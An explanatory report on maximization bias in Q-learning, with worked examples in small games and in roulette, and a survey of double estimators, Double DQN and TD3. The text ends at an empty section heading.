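# Maximization bias and overestimated action values in reinforcement learning agents

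## Action values, Q-learning and the games used here

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Many of these agents keep a running estimate of each action's value and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. The best-known such method is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Its estimates tend to be too high, in large part because of maximization bias, in which the agent treats the largest of several noisy estimates as if it were the largest true value.

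Suppose that two Q-learning agents repeatedly compete for a resource, and each can fight or hold back. If one fights and the other holds back, the fighter gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both hold back, each gets 3. If both fight, each gets 0. Suppose also that each agent currently fights in six meetings out of ten. Holding back then earns 1.8 on average and fighting earns 1.6, so both would do better to fight less. But an agent that overestimates the value of fighting by 0.3 compares 1.9 with 1.8, and fights. If both agents make this mistake at every meeting, each gets 0, although either could have got 1 by holding back.

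It is less clear than the story suggests how often learners make this mistake. A related hope is that agents with deliberately low estimates would fight less. It is far from obvious that either idea applies to language models, because they first learn to predict text, and their later reinforcement learning mostly uses policy gradients, methods that make successful actions more probable without picking the action with the highest estimated value.

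### States, rewards and action values

At each step, a reinforcement learning agent observes a *state*, the information it has about its situation, and picks an *action*. The environment returns a number, the *reward*, and a new state. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose, which assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action.

The agent tries to maximize the sum of its rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. A reward k steps away is multiplied by γ to the power k, where γ is the *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1. Van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, says that the discount factor can express a real preference for early rewards or simply keep the sum finite in a task that never ends. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 3 in every round forever is worth 3 + 2.7 + 2.43 and so on, which comes to 30. With γ = 0, only the current round counts,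 as in the story of the two fighters.

The *action value*, or Q-value, of an action in a state is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts well afterwards. Writing q for the true value, s for the state, a for the action, r for the reward and s′ for the next state, the definition is

q(s, a) = average of { r + γ · max q(s′, a′) }

where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state. An agent that knew q would need no further planning. It could look up the current state and take the action with the largest entry.

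In a repeated game, the designer has to decide what the state contains. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, stress the importance of this choice. Early studies often let a player see only its own previous move, which gave it very little information about the opponent, while a very detailed state can contain more than a player could plausibly remember or learn from. A common compromise, used in the example that follows, is to define the state as the pair of moves from the last round.

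### One update, step by step

The agent does not know q. It keeps a table of estimates, Q, and after each step corrects a single entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · { r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) }

The term r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) is the *target*, the agent's new estimate of the action's value. The *learning rate* α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old entry moves toward the target.

For example, an agent in the contest above, where Hawk means fighting and Dove means holding back, uses α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both sides played Dove last round, and the agent's entry for Hawk in that state is 20. It plays Hawk, the other agent plays Dove, and the reward is 4. The new state is "I played Hawk, the other played Dove", where the table holds 22 for Hawk and 21 for Dove. The larger value is 22, so the target is 4 + 0.9 × 22 = 23.8. This is 3.8 more than the old entry. The agent adds a tenth of this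 difference, which raises the entry from 20 to 20.38. Nothing else in the table changes.

The agent observed only 4 of the 23.8 in that target. The other 19.8 came from its own table. Updating one value estimate from another, instead of from a complete observed outcome, is called *bootstrapping*. The alternative is to wait until the end of a run and use the rewards the agent received. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes this choice as a trade-off. The complete outcome is right on average but noisy, because it adds up every random event in the run. A bootstrapped target contains only one random reward and one random change of state, so it varies less, but it is biased for as long as the table is wrong. In the example, if the true value in the new state was 20 instead of 22, the target was 1.8 too high. The update then made a different entry 0.18 higher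 than it should have been, and later updates can spread the error further.

A small learning rate α preserves a game player's past experience and a large one discards it, as Zheng and colleagues put it. At a constant α of 0.1, an observation from ten updates ago has about a third of the weight of the newest one. The agent can also shrink α as 1/n, where n is the number of times it has updated that entry. In a game with γ = 0, this makes the entry a plain average of all the payoffs so far.

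The agent also needs a way to choose actions while it learns. If it always took the action with the highest estimate, it might never retry one that had an unlucky start. The usual remedy is *epsilon-greedy* choice, in which the agent picks at random among all its actions with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the agent takes the action with the higher estimate 95% of the time, because half of the random picks also land on it. If two such agents both favour Dove and choose independently, both play Dove in about 90% of rounds, exactly one plays Hawk in 9.5%, and both play Hawk in 0.25%.

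Q-learning's target uses the best next action according to the table, whatever the agent does next. As Rawat notes, a Q-learner can therefore behave quite randomly and still estimate the value of playing well. A related method, SARSA, uses the agent's actual next action in the target instead. The standard example is a walk along a cliff, where a fall gives a reward of −100 and each step gives −1. Q-learning settles on the short path along the edge and occasionally falls off when it takes a random step, while SARSA learns to stay farther from the edge. A Q-learner's estimate can therefore exceed the reward the agent actually gets while it explores, even when every entry in its table is correct.

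For a single agent in a fixed environment, Q-learning provably converges to the true action values under mild conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rate must shrink, but not so fast that learning stalls. The result also assumes, as van Hasselt states, that rewards and state changes come from fixed distributions, and this assumption fails in a game against another learner.

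### Three games

Three small games recur throughout this report. In each cell of a game's payoff table, the first number is the payoff to the agent choosing the row and the second is the other agent's. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of policies where neither agent can gain by changing only its own policy. The equilibria given with each table are for a single round.

| Prisoner's dilemma | Other cooperates | Other defects |
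|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Defect | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns an agent 1 more than cooperating, whether the other agent cooperates (4 instead of 3) or defects (1 instead of 0). The only equilibrium is mutual defection, which gives each agent 1, though mutual cooperation would give each 3. Zheng and colleagues' definition of the game also requires that two rounds of mutual cooperation give an agent more than two rounds of taking turns to exploit each other, and these payoffs meet that condition (6 against 4).

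Cooperation can be an equilibrium of the repeated game if the agents are patient and can remember earlier rounds. Suppose that each agent cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Continuing to cooperate is worth 3/(1 − γ), while defecting now gives 4 immediately and 1 in each later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting whenever γ is at least 1/3.

| Chicken | Other plays Dove | Other plays Hawk |
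|---|---|---|
| Dove | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Hawk | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In this game, the best reply to Dove is Hawk and the best reply to Hawk is Dove, so there are two equilibria in which one player fights and the other yields. In a third equilibrium, each player chooses Hawk half the time, both earn 2 on average, and a quarter of rounds end in a fight. Both would earn 3 if they both played Dove, but that is not an equilibrium because either player could gain by switching to Hawk.

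Below, an *aggressive action* is one that, like Hawk, gains the most if the other side yields and loses the most if both sides take it. Defecting in the prisoner's dilemma does not quite fit this definition because, although mutual defection is bad, an agent facing a defector does even worse by cooperating.

| Stag hunt | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Hare | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

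Hunting hare pays 2 whatever the other player does. Hunting stag pays 4 if the other player also hunts stag and nothing otherwise, so it is the better choice only if the other player hunts stag more than half the time. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, as is both hunting hare, and there is again a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts stag half the time and earns 2 on average. The action with the widest range of payoffs is the cooperative one in this game and the aggressive one in Chicken, so a learner that favors risk could look trusting here and warlike there.

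### When the other player is learning too

In Chicken, if the other agent plays Hawk in 20% of rounds, Hawk is worth 3.2 and Dove 2.6, counting only the current round. If the other agent then learns to play Hawk in 70% of rounds, Hawk's value falls to 1.2 and Dove's to 1.6. The better action changes from Hawk to Dove, even though the payoff table stays the same.

From one agent's point of view, the environment is *non-stationary* when it includes other learners, even if the rules of the game are fixed. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) points out that two situations can look identical to an agent but call for different actions, because the other side's policy has changed in between. The less the agents know about each other's policies, the stronger the effect. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that an agent's expected discounted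 return can change while the game and its own policy stay the same. The convergence guarantees for single-agent learning therefore no longer apply, although two Q-learners may still converge.

Old experience also becomes outdated when the opponent changes. Suppose the agent's entry for Hawk was correct at 3.2 before the change. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, five more tries of Hawk bring the entry down to about 2.4 on average, still twice the new true value. If the agent instead averages over all its tries and has already made a hundred, the entry after five more is about 3.1. Averaging shrinks the learning rate over time, as the convergence proof requires, and so the agent adjusts more slowly to the change.

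An estimate that is too high for this reason is an *overestimation*, which means any excess of an estimated value over the true one. It is not maximization bias, because the entry for Hawk would be just as stale if the agent had never taken a maximum. Staleness and maximization bias can be hard to tell apart in a record of two agents fighting too much.

### The argument from biased estimates to conflict

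The worry about the two fighting agents rests on an argument with four steps.

1. Learners overestimate what their actions are worth.
2. The error is larger for aggressive actions than for peaceful ones.
3. The error survives further learning.
4. The surviving error causes more conflict than there would otherwise have been.

The argument requires all four, and any one can fail while the others hold. Overestimation depends on the algorithm and its settings. With γ = 0, for instance, the maximum never affects the agent's table, because the update multiplies it by zero.

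Even a large error may not change the agent's behaviour, because errors affect its preference only when they differ between actions. When the opponent plays Hawk in six rounds out of ten, the true values are 1.6 for Hawk and 1.8 for Dove. If both estimates are 0.5 too high, the agent still prefers Dove. If the estimate is 0.5 too high for Hawk and 0.2 too high for Dove, the agent prefers Hawk by 2.1 to 2.0. Intuitively, we might expect Hawk to have the larger error because its payoffs range from 0 to 4, while Dove's range from 1 to 3, and a wider range leaves more room for a wrong estimate.

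An overestimate of Hawk's value may not persist, because an agent that overrates Hawk will play it and collect evidence that could correct the estimate. Every fight brings a reward of 0, which lowers the estimate. Whether this is enough to correct it depends on how fast the agent learns, how it explores, and what the opponent does in the meantime.

Whether a lasting error leads to conflict depends on the game. In Chicken, if only one agent overrates Hawk and sticks to it, the other does best to yield, and the pair can end up in an equilibrium with one winner and no fights. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, even an agent with accurate estimates defects. In the stag hunt, if both agents overrate the riskier action, they hunt the stag together.

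## Why the maximum of noisy estimates is too high

Reinforcement learning agents overestimate what their actions are worth, and much of the reason is statistical. Suppose an agent has two actions, both truly worth 0, and the errors in its two estimates are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Each estimate is correct on average. But the larger of the two is −1 only when both are too low, which happens a quarter of the time, and is +1 otherwise. Its average is therefore 0.5, although both actions are worth 0.

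### The definition and its proof

Let Q(a) be the agent's estimate for action a, and suppose that every estimate is *unbiased*, meaning correct on average. Writing E for the average over all the ways chance could have turned out,

E[ max Q(a) ] ≥ max E[ Q(a) ]

The maximization bias is the average of the largest estimate minus the average of the estimate for the truly best action. It is never negative, because the largest estimate is always at least as large as the estimate for the truly best action. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, a general result about averages of convex functions such as the maximum. The bias is zero only if a truly best action has the highest estimate every time.

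The average here is over repetitions of the whole experiment, as van Hasselt points out. In any one repetition the largest estimate can be too low, and in the example this happens a quarter of the time.

Q-learning uses the same table to choose the next action that looks best and to estimate that action's value, which *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) identifies as the root cause of the bias. If an action looks best partly because noise raised its estimate, the same noise raises the target. Double Q-learning, the best-known correction, uses two tables for this reason. Decision analysts call the same statistical effect the *optimizer's curse*, as Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) note in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*.

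### How large the bias is

The bias grows with the noise and with the number of actions. The table shows the bias when all actions have the same true value and their estimates have independent errors.

| Number of actions | Normal noise, standard deviation 1 | Uniform noise between −1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.98 |

Doubling the noise doubles every entry. Adding actions has a weaker effect, and each new action adds less than the one before. For normal noise with standard deviation σ and M actions, *QSIM* (2026) proves that the bias is at most σ times the square root of 2 ln M. This bound is 2.15σ for ten actions and 3.03σ for a hundred, which is somewhat loose but grows at about the right rate.

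The uniform case comes from the first analysis of the problem, by Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They supposed that each estimate has an independent error spread evenly between −ε and ε. The largest of n numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 averages n/(n + 1). Stretching that range to run from −ε to ε turns this into ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). The Q-learning target multiplies the next state's value by γ, so a single update overestimates by at most

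γ · ε · (n − 1)/(n + 1)

on average. The overestimate reaches this size only if all n actions are equally good. It is zero if the best action is so far ahead that no combination of errors could put another action on top.

With normal noise of standard deviation 1, the bias is 0.56 when two actions are equally good, 0.20 when one is better by 1, and 0.05 when it is better by 2. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected little bias in games, where few moves are usually good, and more in navigation, where many moves lead to places of about equal merit. Not all the small games in this report fit that expectation. In the mixed equilibrium of Chicken, Hawk and Dove are worth exactly the same to each player, so the bias is at its largest.

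### How bootstrapping accumulates it

So far the error concerns one maximum in one state. Bootstrapping passes it back to earlier states, where another maximum adds to it.

Suppose an agent passes through three states in a row, each with four actions, and no action earns any reward, so all true values are 0. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let every estimate carry independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

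In the last state, the highest of the four estimates averages 1.03, so an action that leads there gets a target of 0.9 × 1.03 = 0.93. All four actions in the middle state lead there, so their estimates scatter around 0.93, and the highest of them averages 0.93 + 1.03 = 1.96. An action that leads to the middle state therefore gets a target of 0.9 × 1.96 = 1.76. The highest estimate in the first state then averages 1.76 + 1.03 = 2.79, and any action that leads to the first state gets a target of 0.9 × 2.79 = 2.51. The bias in the target grows with each step back, although the noise in each state is the same.

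With more states, the bias would keep growing towards a ceiling of γb/(1 − γ), where b is the bias from a single maximum. The ceiling is 9.3 here, but it would be 1.5 with γ = 0.6 and about 102 with γ = 0.99. Real estimates become less noisy as data come in, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are not predictions for any given learner.

Underestimates do not build up in the same way as overestimates, because the maximum tends to select estimates that are too high, passing their errors on, and tends to skip those that are too low. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate bounds for the two kinds of error, with a sharper bound for negative errors. These are upper bounds, so the errors themselves may not show this difference in every run.

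Thrun and Schwartz worked out when the accumulated error should lead to bad choices. In their setting, the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that, so values ought to rise as it gets closer. If every update makes the largest possible error, the value one step before the final move is γ(1 + c), where c = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1). When γ exceeds 1/(1 + c), this value is greater than 1, and moves farther from the goal look better than nearer ones. With five actions (n = 5) and ε = 0.1, that happens at any γ above about 0.94.

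Long paths need even more accurate estimates, because discounting makes the values of neighbouring states far from the goal very similar. For a path of 60 steps with five actions, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that ε must be below 0.0094, under 1% of the reward at the goal, or no discount factor will work. They then trained a simulated robot to drive around an obstacle. With their most successful method, the robot failed completely once γ reached 0.98. With one of the less successful methods, the learned values were often too high by 10 or more, although the largest reward was 1.

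### Roulette

In van Hasselt's best-known demonstration, a Q-learner plays roulette. It can place any of 170 different $1 bets, all but one of which lose 5.3 cents on average (the other loses 7.9 cents). It can also walk away, which ends the game and is worth $0. Every bet leads back to the same state, the agent never runs out of money, and the discount factor is 0.95. The best action after any bet is to leave, so the true value of a typical bet is minus 5.3 cents.

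The agent updated all 171 entries in each trial, so every entry was updated equally often. Van Hasselt tried two learning-rate schedules and averaged the results of each over ten runs. After 100,000 trials with a learning rate of 1/n, where n is the number of updates, Q-learning's estimates for all the bets were between $22.63 and $22.67. With a rate of 1/n to the power 0.8, which shrinks more slowly, they were between $9.58 and $9.64. An agent that acted on either set of estimates would never stop betting.

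The narrow ranges suggest how this happens. A bet on a single number pays $36 if it wins, so after a few trials some bets look extremely good. Every bet leads back to the same state, so the highest estimate enters the target of every bet, and soon all the estimates are too high by about the same amount. This shared error would do little harm if the agent had to bet, but it matters here because the agent can also walk away. Walking away ends the game, so its target contains no maximum and its value stays at 0 while the estimates for the bets rise.

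The agent then corrects the error extremely slowly. With an entry of $22.65, the next target averages about −0.05 + 0.95 × 22.67, or $21.48. That is $1.17 lower, but at trial 100,000 a learning rate of 1/n lowers the entry by only about a thousandth of a cent. More generally, when all the entries share an error, each update removes only a fraction α(1 − γ) of it. With α = 1/n, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−(1 − γ)), or n^(−0.05) here, so ten times as many trials remove only about 11% of it. After 100,000 trials, a little over half of a shared initial error would remain. The other schedule would leave about a tenth, though new errors keep occurring under both.

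Roulette is close to a worst case for overestimation because it has many nearly equal actions, very noisy payoffs, a high discount factor and a single state that leads back to itself. A repeated matrix game also has a single state that leads back to itself, and often a high discount factor, but it usually has only two actions and much less noise.

### Left or right

In a standard textbook example, the bias changes what an agent does. The agent starts in state A, where it can go right, which ends the episode with a reward of 0, or left, which leads to state B, also with a reward of 0. State B has many actions, each of which ends the episode with a random reward with mean −0.1 and standard deviation 1. When γ = 1, going left has a true value of −0.1 and going right has a true value of 0, so going left is always the wrong choice.

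Suppose B has ten actions, all estimates start at 0, and α = 0.1. After the agent has tried each action in B once, each estimate is a tenth of one random reward. The estimates average −0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the highest is about 0.14 on average. The target for going left uses this highest estimate, so going left now looks better than going right. If the agent used plain averages and tried all ten actions equally often, it would need to try each about 240 times before the highest estimate fell below 0 on average.

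In the textbook's simulation, Q-learning with ε = 0.1 at first chooses left far more often than right. After 300 episodes it still goes left in about 10% of episodes, compared with the 5% that random exploration alone would produce. *Analysis of approximate linear programming solution to Markov decision problem* (2025) repeated the experiment and again found substantial overestimation.

The preference for left fades partly because the agent keeps picking the actions in B that it overrates, and the lower-than-expected rewards bring its estimates down. Van Hasselt makes the same point about another of his experiments, in which epsilon-greedy choice probably reduced the overestimation. The roulette player updated every bet equally often, so its overrated bets got no extra correction.

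### Why it still converges

This bias is consistent with the proof that Q-learning with a table converges to the true action values, because the proof concerns the limit of infinitely many updates. As the agent collects more data, the noise in its estimates shrinks, and so does the bias. For two equally good actions whose payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the bias in the larger average is 0.56 after one try of each, 0.056 after a hundred and 0.0056 after ten thousand.

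The theorem's condition on the learning rates also does not guarantee that the estimates become correct within any useful time. It requires only that, for each entry, the rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number. Both roulette schedules meet this condition, so both tables would eventually become correct.

Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, remark that convergence may become visible only after millions of iterations. They also proved a lower bound on the bias for a simple case, in which an action leads to a state with k further actions, each with normal rewards of standard deviation σ. If the agent has tried each of the k actions N times, the estimate for the first action is too high by at least

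0.68 · γ · σ · √(ln k) / √N

on average. Halving this minimum therefore takes four times as much data. With ten further actions, σ = 1 and γ = 0.9, it is about 0.09 after a hundred tries of each.

Starting from correct values does not prevent the bias. *A Discrete-Time Switching System Analysis of Q-learning* (Lee, Hu and He, 2021) showed that if the starting estimates are right on average, the expected error is never negative at any later step. A lower-bound proof in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a learner that starts at the true values. The proof includes a state with two actions specifically to capture overestimation.

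### The effect of the learning rate and the discount factor

Many agents use a constant learning rate, which the convergence theorem does not cover. Their estimates never settle, because the latest rewards always carry some weight. With α = 0.1 and rewards that have a standard deviation of 1, an estimate keeps fluctuating with a standard deviation of about 0.23. If two actions are equally good and the agent tries them equally often, the larger estimate stays too high by about 0.13 on average, however long the agent trains.

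A small constant rate can still do much better than a shrinking one over a realistic training period, because it reduces early errors faster. With γ = 0.95, a constant rate of 0.05 would leave about 8% of an early shared error after 1,000 updates of each entry, compared with about 70% for a rate of 1/n.

*Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning* (Wagenbach and Sabatelli, 2022) measured the effects of the learning rate and the discount factor γ in a small grid designed by van Hasselt. Each step before the goal gives a reward of −12 or +10 with equal probability, and the goal gives +5. The true value of the starting square is about 0.36 at γ = 0.95. Q-learning with a shrinking learning rate overestimated it by 14.43. A constant rate of 0.05 reduced the error to 0.095, and lowering γ to 0.6 reduced it to 1.25.

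In another experiment, a neural network learned to balance a pole on a cart. With γ = 0.999, the correct starting value was about 181, and the estimate was too high by 1,459. With γ = 0.97, the correct value was about 34, and the estimate was too high by only 3.5. The agent balanced the pole equally well in both cases.

However, lowering the discount factor γ also changes the agent's objective. Wagenbach and Sabatelli warn that an agent with a low γ may not learn the best policy. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a γ below 1/3 would also remove the incentive to cooperate.

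### What maximization bias is not

Larger problems have too many states for a table, so the agent uses a *function approximator*, often a neural network, to estimate values for states it has never seen. The network's *approximation error* can be positive or negative and can occur even when no maximum is taken. In *Averaged-DQN*, Anschel, Baram and Shimkin (2016) separate this error from the overestimation error. The approximation error is the gap between the network's output and its training target, and the overestimation error is what the maximum adds to the target itself. Approximation error contributes to overestimation error because errors that vary across actions are enough to bias the maximum upward.

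Overestimation therefore doesn't require random rewards. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) fitted smooth curves to exact, noise-free values for ten equally good actions, using different sample points for each action. The highest curve was above the true value almost everywhere. They also proved a bound that holds whatever the source of the errors. If m actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimates sum to zero but have a mean square of C, the highest estimate is too high by at least the square root of C/(m − 1). For four actions and C = 1, that is 0.58. Outdated estimates of a changing opponent can also make the maximum too high.

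*Optimism* is a designer's choice to set initial values high so that the agent will try unfamiliar actions. It is strongest before the agent has any data and fades with experience. Maximization bias appears only after updating and can affect actions the agent has tried many times. Van Hasselt and colleagues call it "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". In the roulette experiment, a starting value of $0 was slightly optimistic because every bet has a negative expected value, and the estimates then rose to $9 and $22.

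Maximization bias also differs from *overconfidence* in the everyday sense, which is an error in a stated probability. For example, a person or a language model might assign 90% confidence to answers that are right 70% of the time. A Q-learner produces value estimates without attaching probabilities to them, and those estimates can be far too high.

Researchers measure overestimation against different standards. Wagenbach and Sabatelli compare an estimate with the value of acting as well as possible, which is also this report's definition of a true action value. Nagarajan and colleagues compare it with the return the agent would get by always following its current table. Suppose the best possible policy has a return of 10, the table's estimate is 9, and the agent's current policy has a return of 7. The estimate is 1 too low by the first standard and 2 too high by the second.

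## Double estimators, minimums and ensembles

Q-learning overestimates action values because it uses the same table of noisy estimates to choose the next action and to value it. Researchers have tried valuing the action with a second table, taking the lowest of several estimates, and averaging estimates to reduce the noise. None of these methods removes the error in general, and some turn an overestimate into an underestimate, which can also lead an agent to choose the wrong action.

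### Two tables instead of one

Van Hasselt's double Q-learning keeps two tables, A and B. After each step, the agent tosses a coin to decide which table to update. If the coin picks A, the agent finds the action a* with the highest entry for the next state in A, but takes the value of that action from B:

A(s, a) ← A(s, a) + α · { r + γ · B(s′, a*) − A(s, a) }

If the coin picks B, the two tables swap roles. Each step updates only one table, so the two tables learn from different experience. The agent can still use both to choose its actions, for example by acting epsilon-greedily on their average.

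In the earlier example of an update, the agent played Hawk against Dove, received 4, and reached a state where its table held 22 for Hawk and 21 for Dove. Suppose that this was table A, and that table B holds 19 for Hawk and 20.5 for Dove. Hawk is the best action according to A, so the target uses B's entry for Hawk, even though B's entry for Dove is higher. The target is 4 + 0.9 × 19 = 21.1 instead of 23.8. With α = 0.1, the old entry of 20 rises to 20.11 instead of 20.38.

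If both tables are correct on average and their errors are independent, the value obtained this way is, on average, either too low or exactly right. The errors in B don't affect which action looks best in A, so the chosen action's entry in B equals its true value on average. The expected result is therefore an average of the actions' true values, weighted by the probability that each action looks best in A. This average cannot exceed the highest true value, and it equals that value only if the action chosen from A is always a truly best one.

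If all the actions are equally good, any choice is a best one, so the error is zero however noisy the tables are. Q-learning's bias is largest in this case, as in the mixed equilibrium of Chicken. Roulette is roughly such a case too, and there double Q-learning approached the true values much faster than Q-learning and showed no significant underestimation.

Van Hasselt also proved that double Q-learning converges to the true action values under much the same conditions as Q-learning, provided that both tables keep receiving updates.

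### A worked example

Suppose two actions have true values of 0 and −1, and every estimate has independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The true value of the best action is 0. The larger of the two estimates from a single table averages about +0.20. With two tables, the worse action looks better in table A about 24% of the time. Its true value is −1, so the double estimator averages about −0.24.

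| Gap between the true values | Error of the single estimator | Error of the double estimator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.56 | 0 |
| 1 | +0.20 | −0.24 |
| 2 | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| 3 | +0.01 | −0.05 |

A gap of 1 is close to the worst case for the double estimator, because picking the wrong action loses less value when the gap is smaller and happens less often when it is larger.

The table makes double Q-learning look slightly better than it should, because each of its two Q-tables gets as much data as the single one. If the two split that data instead, the noise in each has a standard deviation of about 1.41. At a gap of 1, the wrong action then looks better 31% of the time, and the error is −0.31.

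It is less clear how much this sharing hinders learning over a whole training run. Van Hasselt argued that double Q-learning uses data as efficiently as Q-learning, because both tables can guide the agent's choices. Weng, He and colleagues (2020), in *The Mean-Squared Error of Double Q-Learning*, found that double Q-learning learns more slowly at first if the learning rates are the same. If double Q-learning has twice the learning rate and the agent uses the average of its two tables, the two methods have the same mean squared error in the limit. The error of either table alone is at least as large as Q-learning's. However, the proof assumes that a single policy is best and that both methods converge, and it analyses the late stage, when the agent has already identified the best actions. Little maximization bias remains by then, so the result doesn't show which method is better early on,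 when the bias matters most.

### Double DQN and the Atari games

The deep Q-network (DQN) applied Q-learning with a neural network to Atari 2600 games. It stores past steps in a *replay buffer* and trains on random batches of them. It computes its targets with a *target network*, an older copy of the main network refreshed at intervals, so the targets do not shift with every update.

Van Hasselt and colleagues used this copy as a second estimator. In their Double DQN, the main network picks the next action and the target network estimates that action's value. This required only a small change to DQN and no additional network.

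"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" (2015) compared DQN with Double DQN and found that DQN overestimated action values in all 49 games tested. The games were deterministic, so the errors came from the learning process and not from random rewards. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester scores 100%, the median score was 93% with DQN and 115% with Double DQN. When the agents started from positions a human expert had reached, the median was 47% with DQN and 88% with Double DQN, and some tuning raised Double DQN's median to 117%.

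In two of the games, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's scores fell just as its value estimates began to climb far above the true values. Learning was much more stable with Double DQN, which suggests that overestimation caused the drop in scores. But in Pong, DQN played optimally despite overestimating slightly, which is possible if the error is similar for every action.

The two networks in Double DQN are far from independent. They are identical immediately after each refresh of the target network, and the method is then ordinary Q-learning. The tuned version refreshed the target network every 30,000 frames instead of every 10,000, which gave the networks more time to become different.

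### The bias that Double DQN leaves

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found that Double DQN's estimates still exceeded the agents' actual returns in 56 of 57 Atari games. The exception was Montezuma's Revenge, where their agents earned no reward.

Their own method is closer to the original double Q-learning. It trains two value estimates, draws a separate batch of past steps for each, and uses each one to value the actions that the other selects. In the main version, the two estimates are separate outputs of one network and share its hidden layers. This version overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its average score over the middle half of the results was 31% higher.

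The new method also updates its network half as often as Double DQN, which might by itself slow the build-up of errors. To test this, Nagarajan and colleagues ran the new method at Double DQN's update rate on 11 games. Its scores fell, but it still overestimated less than Double DQN. Halving Double DQN's update rate did not improve its scores.

Making the two estimates more independent reduced the overestimation further. With two entirely separate networks, the agents often underestimated, as expected from the theory of the double estimator. But their overall score was only 23% above Double DQN's, compared with 31% for the version with shared layers. Giving each estimate its own replay buffer reduced the bias again, but slightly lowered the scores of the shared version and substantially lowered those of the separate networks.

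These results suggest that much of the bias in Double DQN comes from the similarity of its two networks. They also show that the least biased agent is not necessarily the best player. Separate networks and separate data make each estimate harder to learn, which can hurt performance more than the reduction in bias helps it.

### The smaller of two critics

A robot that sets the force in each of its joints has a continuous range of actions, so it cannot look up the highest value in a table. *Actor-critic* methods instead train a policy, the *actor*, to choose actions, and use a learned value estimate, the *critic*, to evaluate them. Training shifts the actor toward actions with high estimated values, including overestimated ones, even though it involves no explicit maximum.

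Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, proved that this produces overestimation under some basic assumptions. Their proof compares two small updates to the same policy, one that follows the critic and one that follows the true values. The critic rates the first updated policy at least as highly as the second, while the second is at least as good as the first by the true values. If the critic does not underrate the second policy, its rating of the first must therefore be at least as high as the first policy's true value. They also measured the bias in two simulated walking tasks and found clear overestimation by DDPG, a standard actor-critic method.

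Double DQN's method barely reduced overestimation in actor-critic agents. The actor changes slowly, so the current network and its older copy gave nearly the same values. Using two actor-critic pairs, with each critic valuing the other pair's actions, worked better but still led to overestimation, because the pairs shared a replay buffer and learned from each other's values.

The method that Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, known as TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their two values for the actor's next action:

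target = r + γ · min { Q₁(s′, a′), Q₂(s′, a′) }

where a′ is the action the actor would take in the next state. Both critics learn from this same target. The target cannot be higher than it would have been with the first critic alone, but it can easily be too low.

In the worked example, if the agent selects an action with the first estimate and then uses the smaller of the two estimates of that action's value, the error is −0.58 when the true values differ by 1, compared with −0.24 for the double estimator. When the two actions are equally good, the double estimator is unbiased, but the error from taking the minimum is −0.28. These figures apply when the two critics make independent errors. Real critics share data and targets, so their errors are similar and taking the minimum lowers the value by less. If the two critics were identical, taking the minimum would have no effect and the full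 overestimate would remain.

Fujimoto and colleagues considered underestimation far preferable to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with low estimated values and so does not spread those errors. But an agent that avoids an underrated action also collects little evidence that could raise its estimated value.

Taking the minimum also penalizes actions with uncertain estimates. If two actions are both worth 1, but the critics' estimates have a standard deviation of 0.2 for the first and 1 for the second, the smaller of two independent estimates averages 0.89 for the first and 0.44 for the second. Fujimoto and colleagues describe this preference for states with reliable estimates as a secondary benefit that makes updates safer. Methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data use stronger versions of the same idea.

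Later papers disagree about which error remains in TD3. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) warns that TD3 can underestimate, and combines its pessimistic values with a second actor that explores more optimistically. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts TD3 among the methods that still overestimate. Both could be right, because the sign of the bias depends on how noisy the critics are and how similar their errors are. The argument that biased estimates lead to conflict starts from the claim that learners overestimate, and for agents trained this way that claim has to be checked in each case.

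### Choosing the number of estimates

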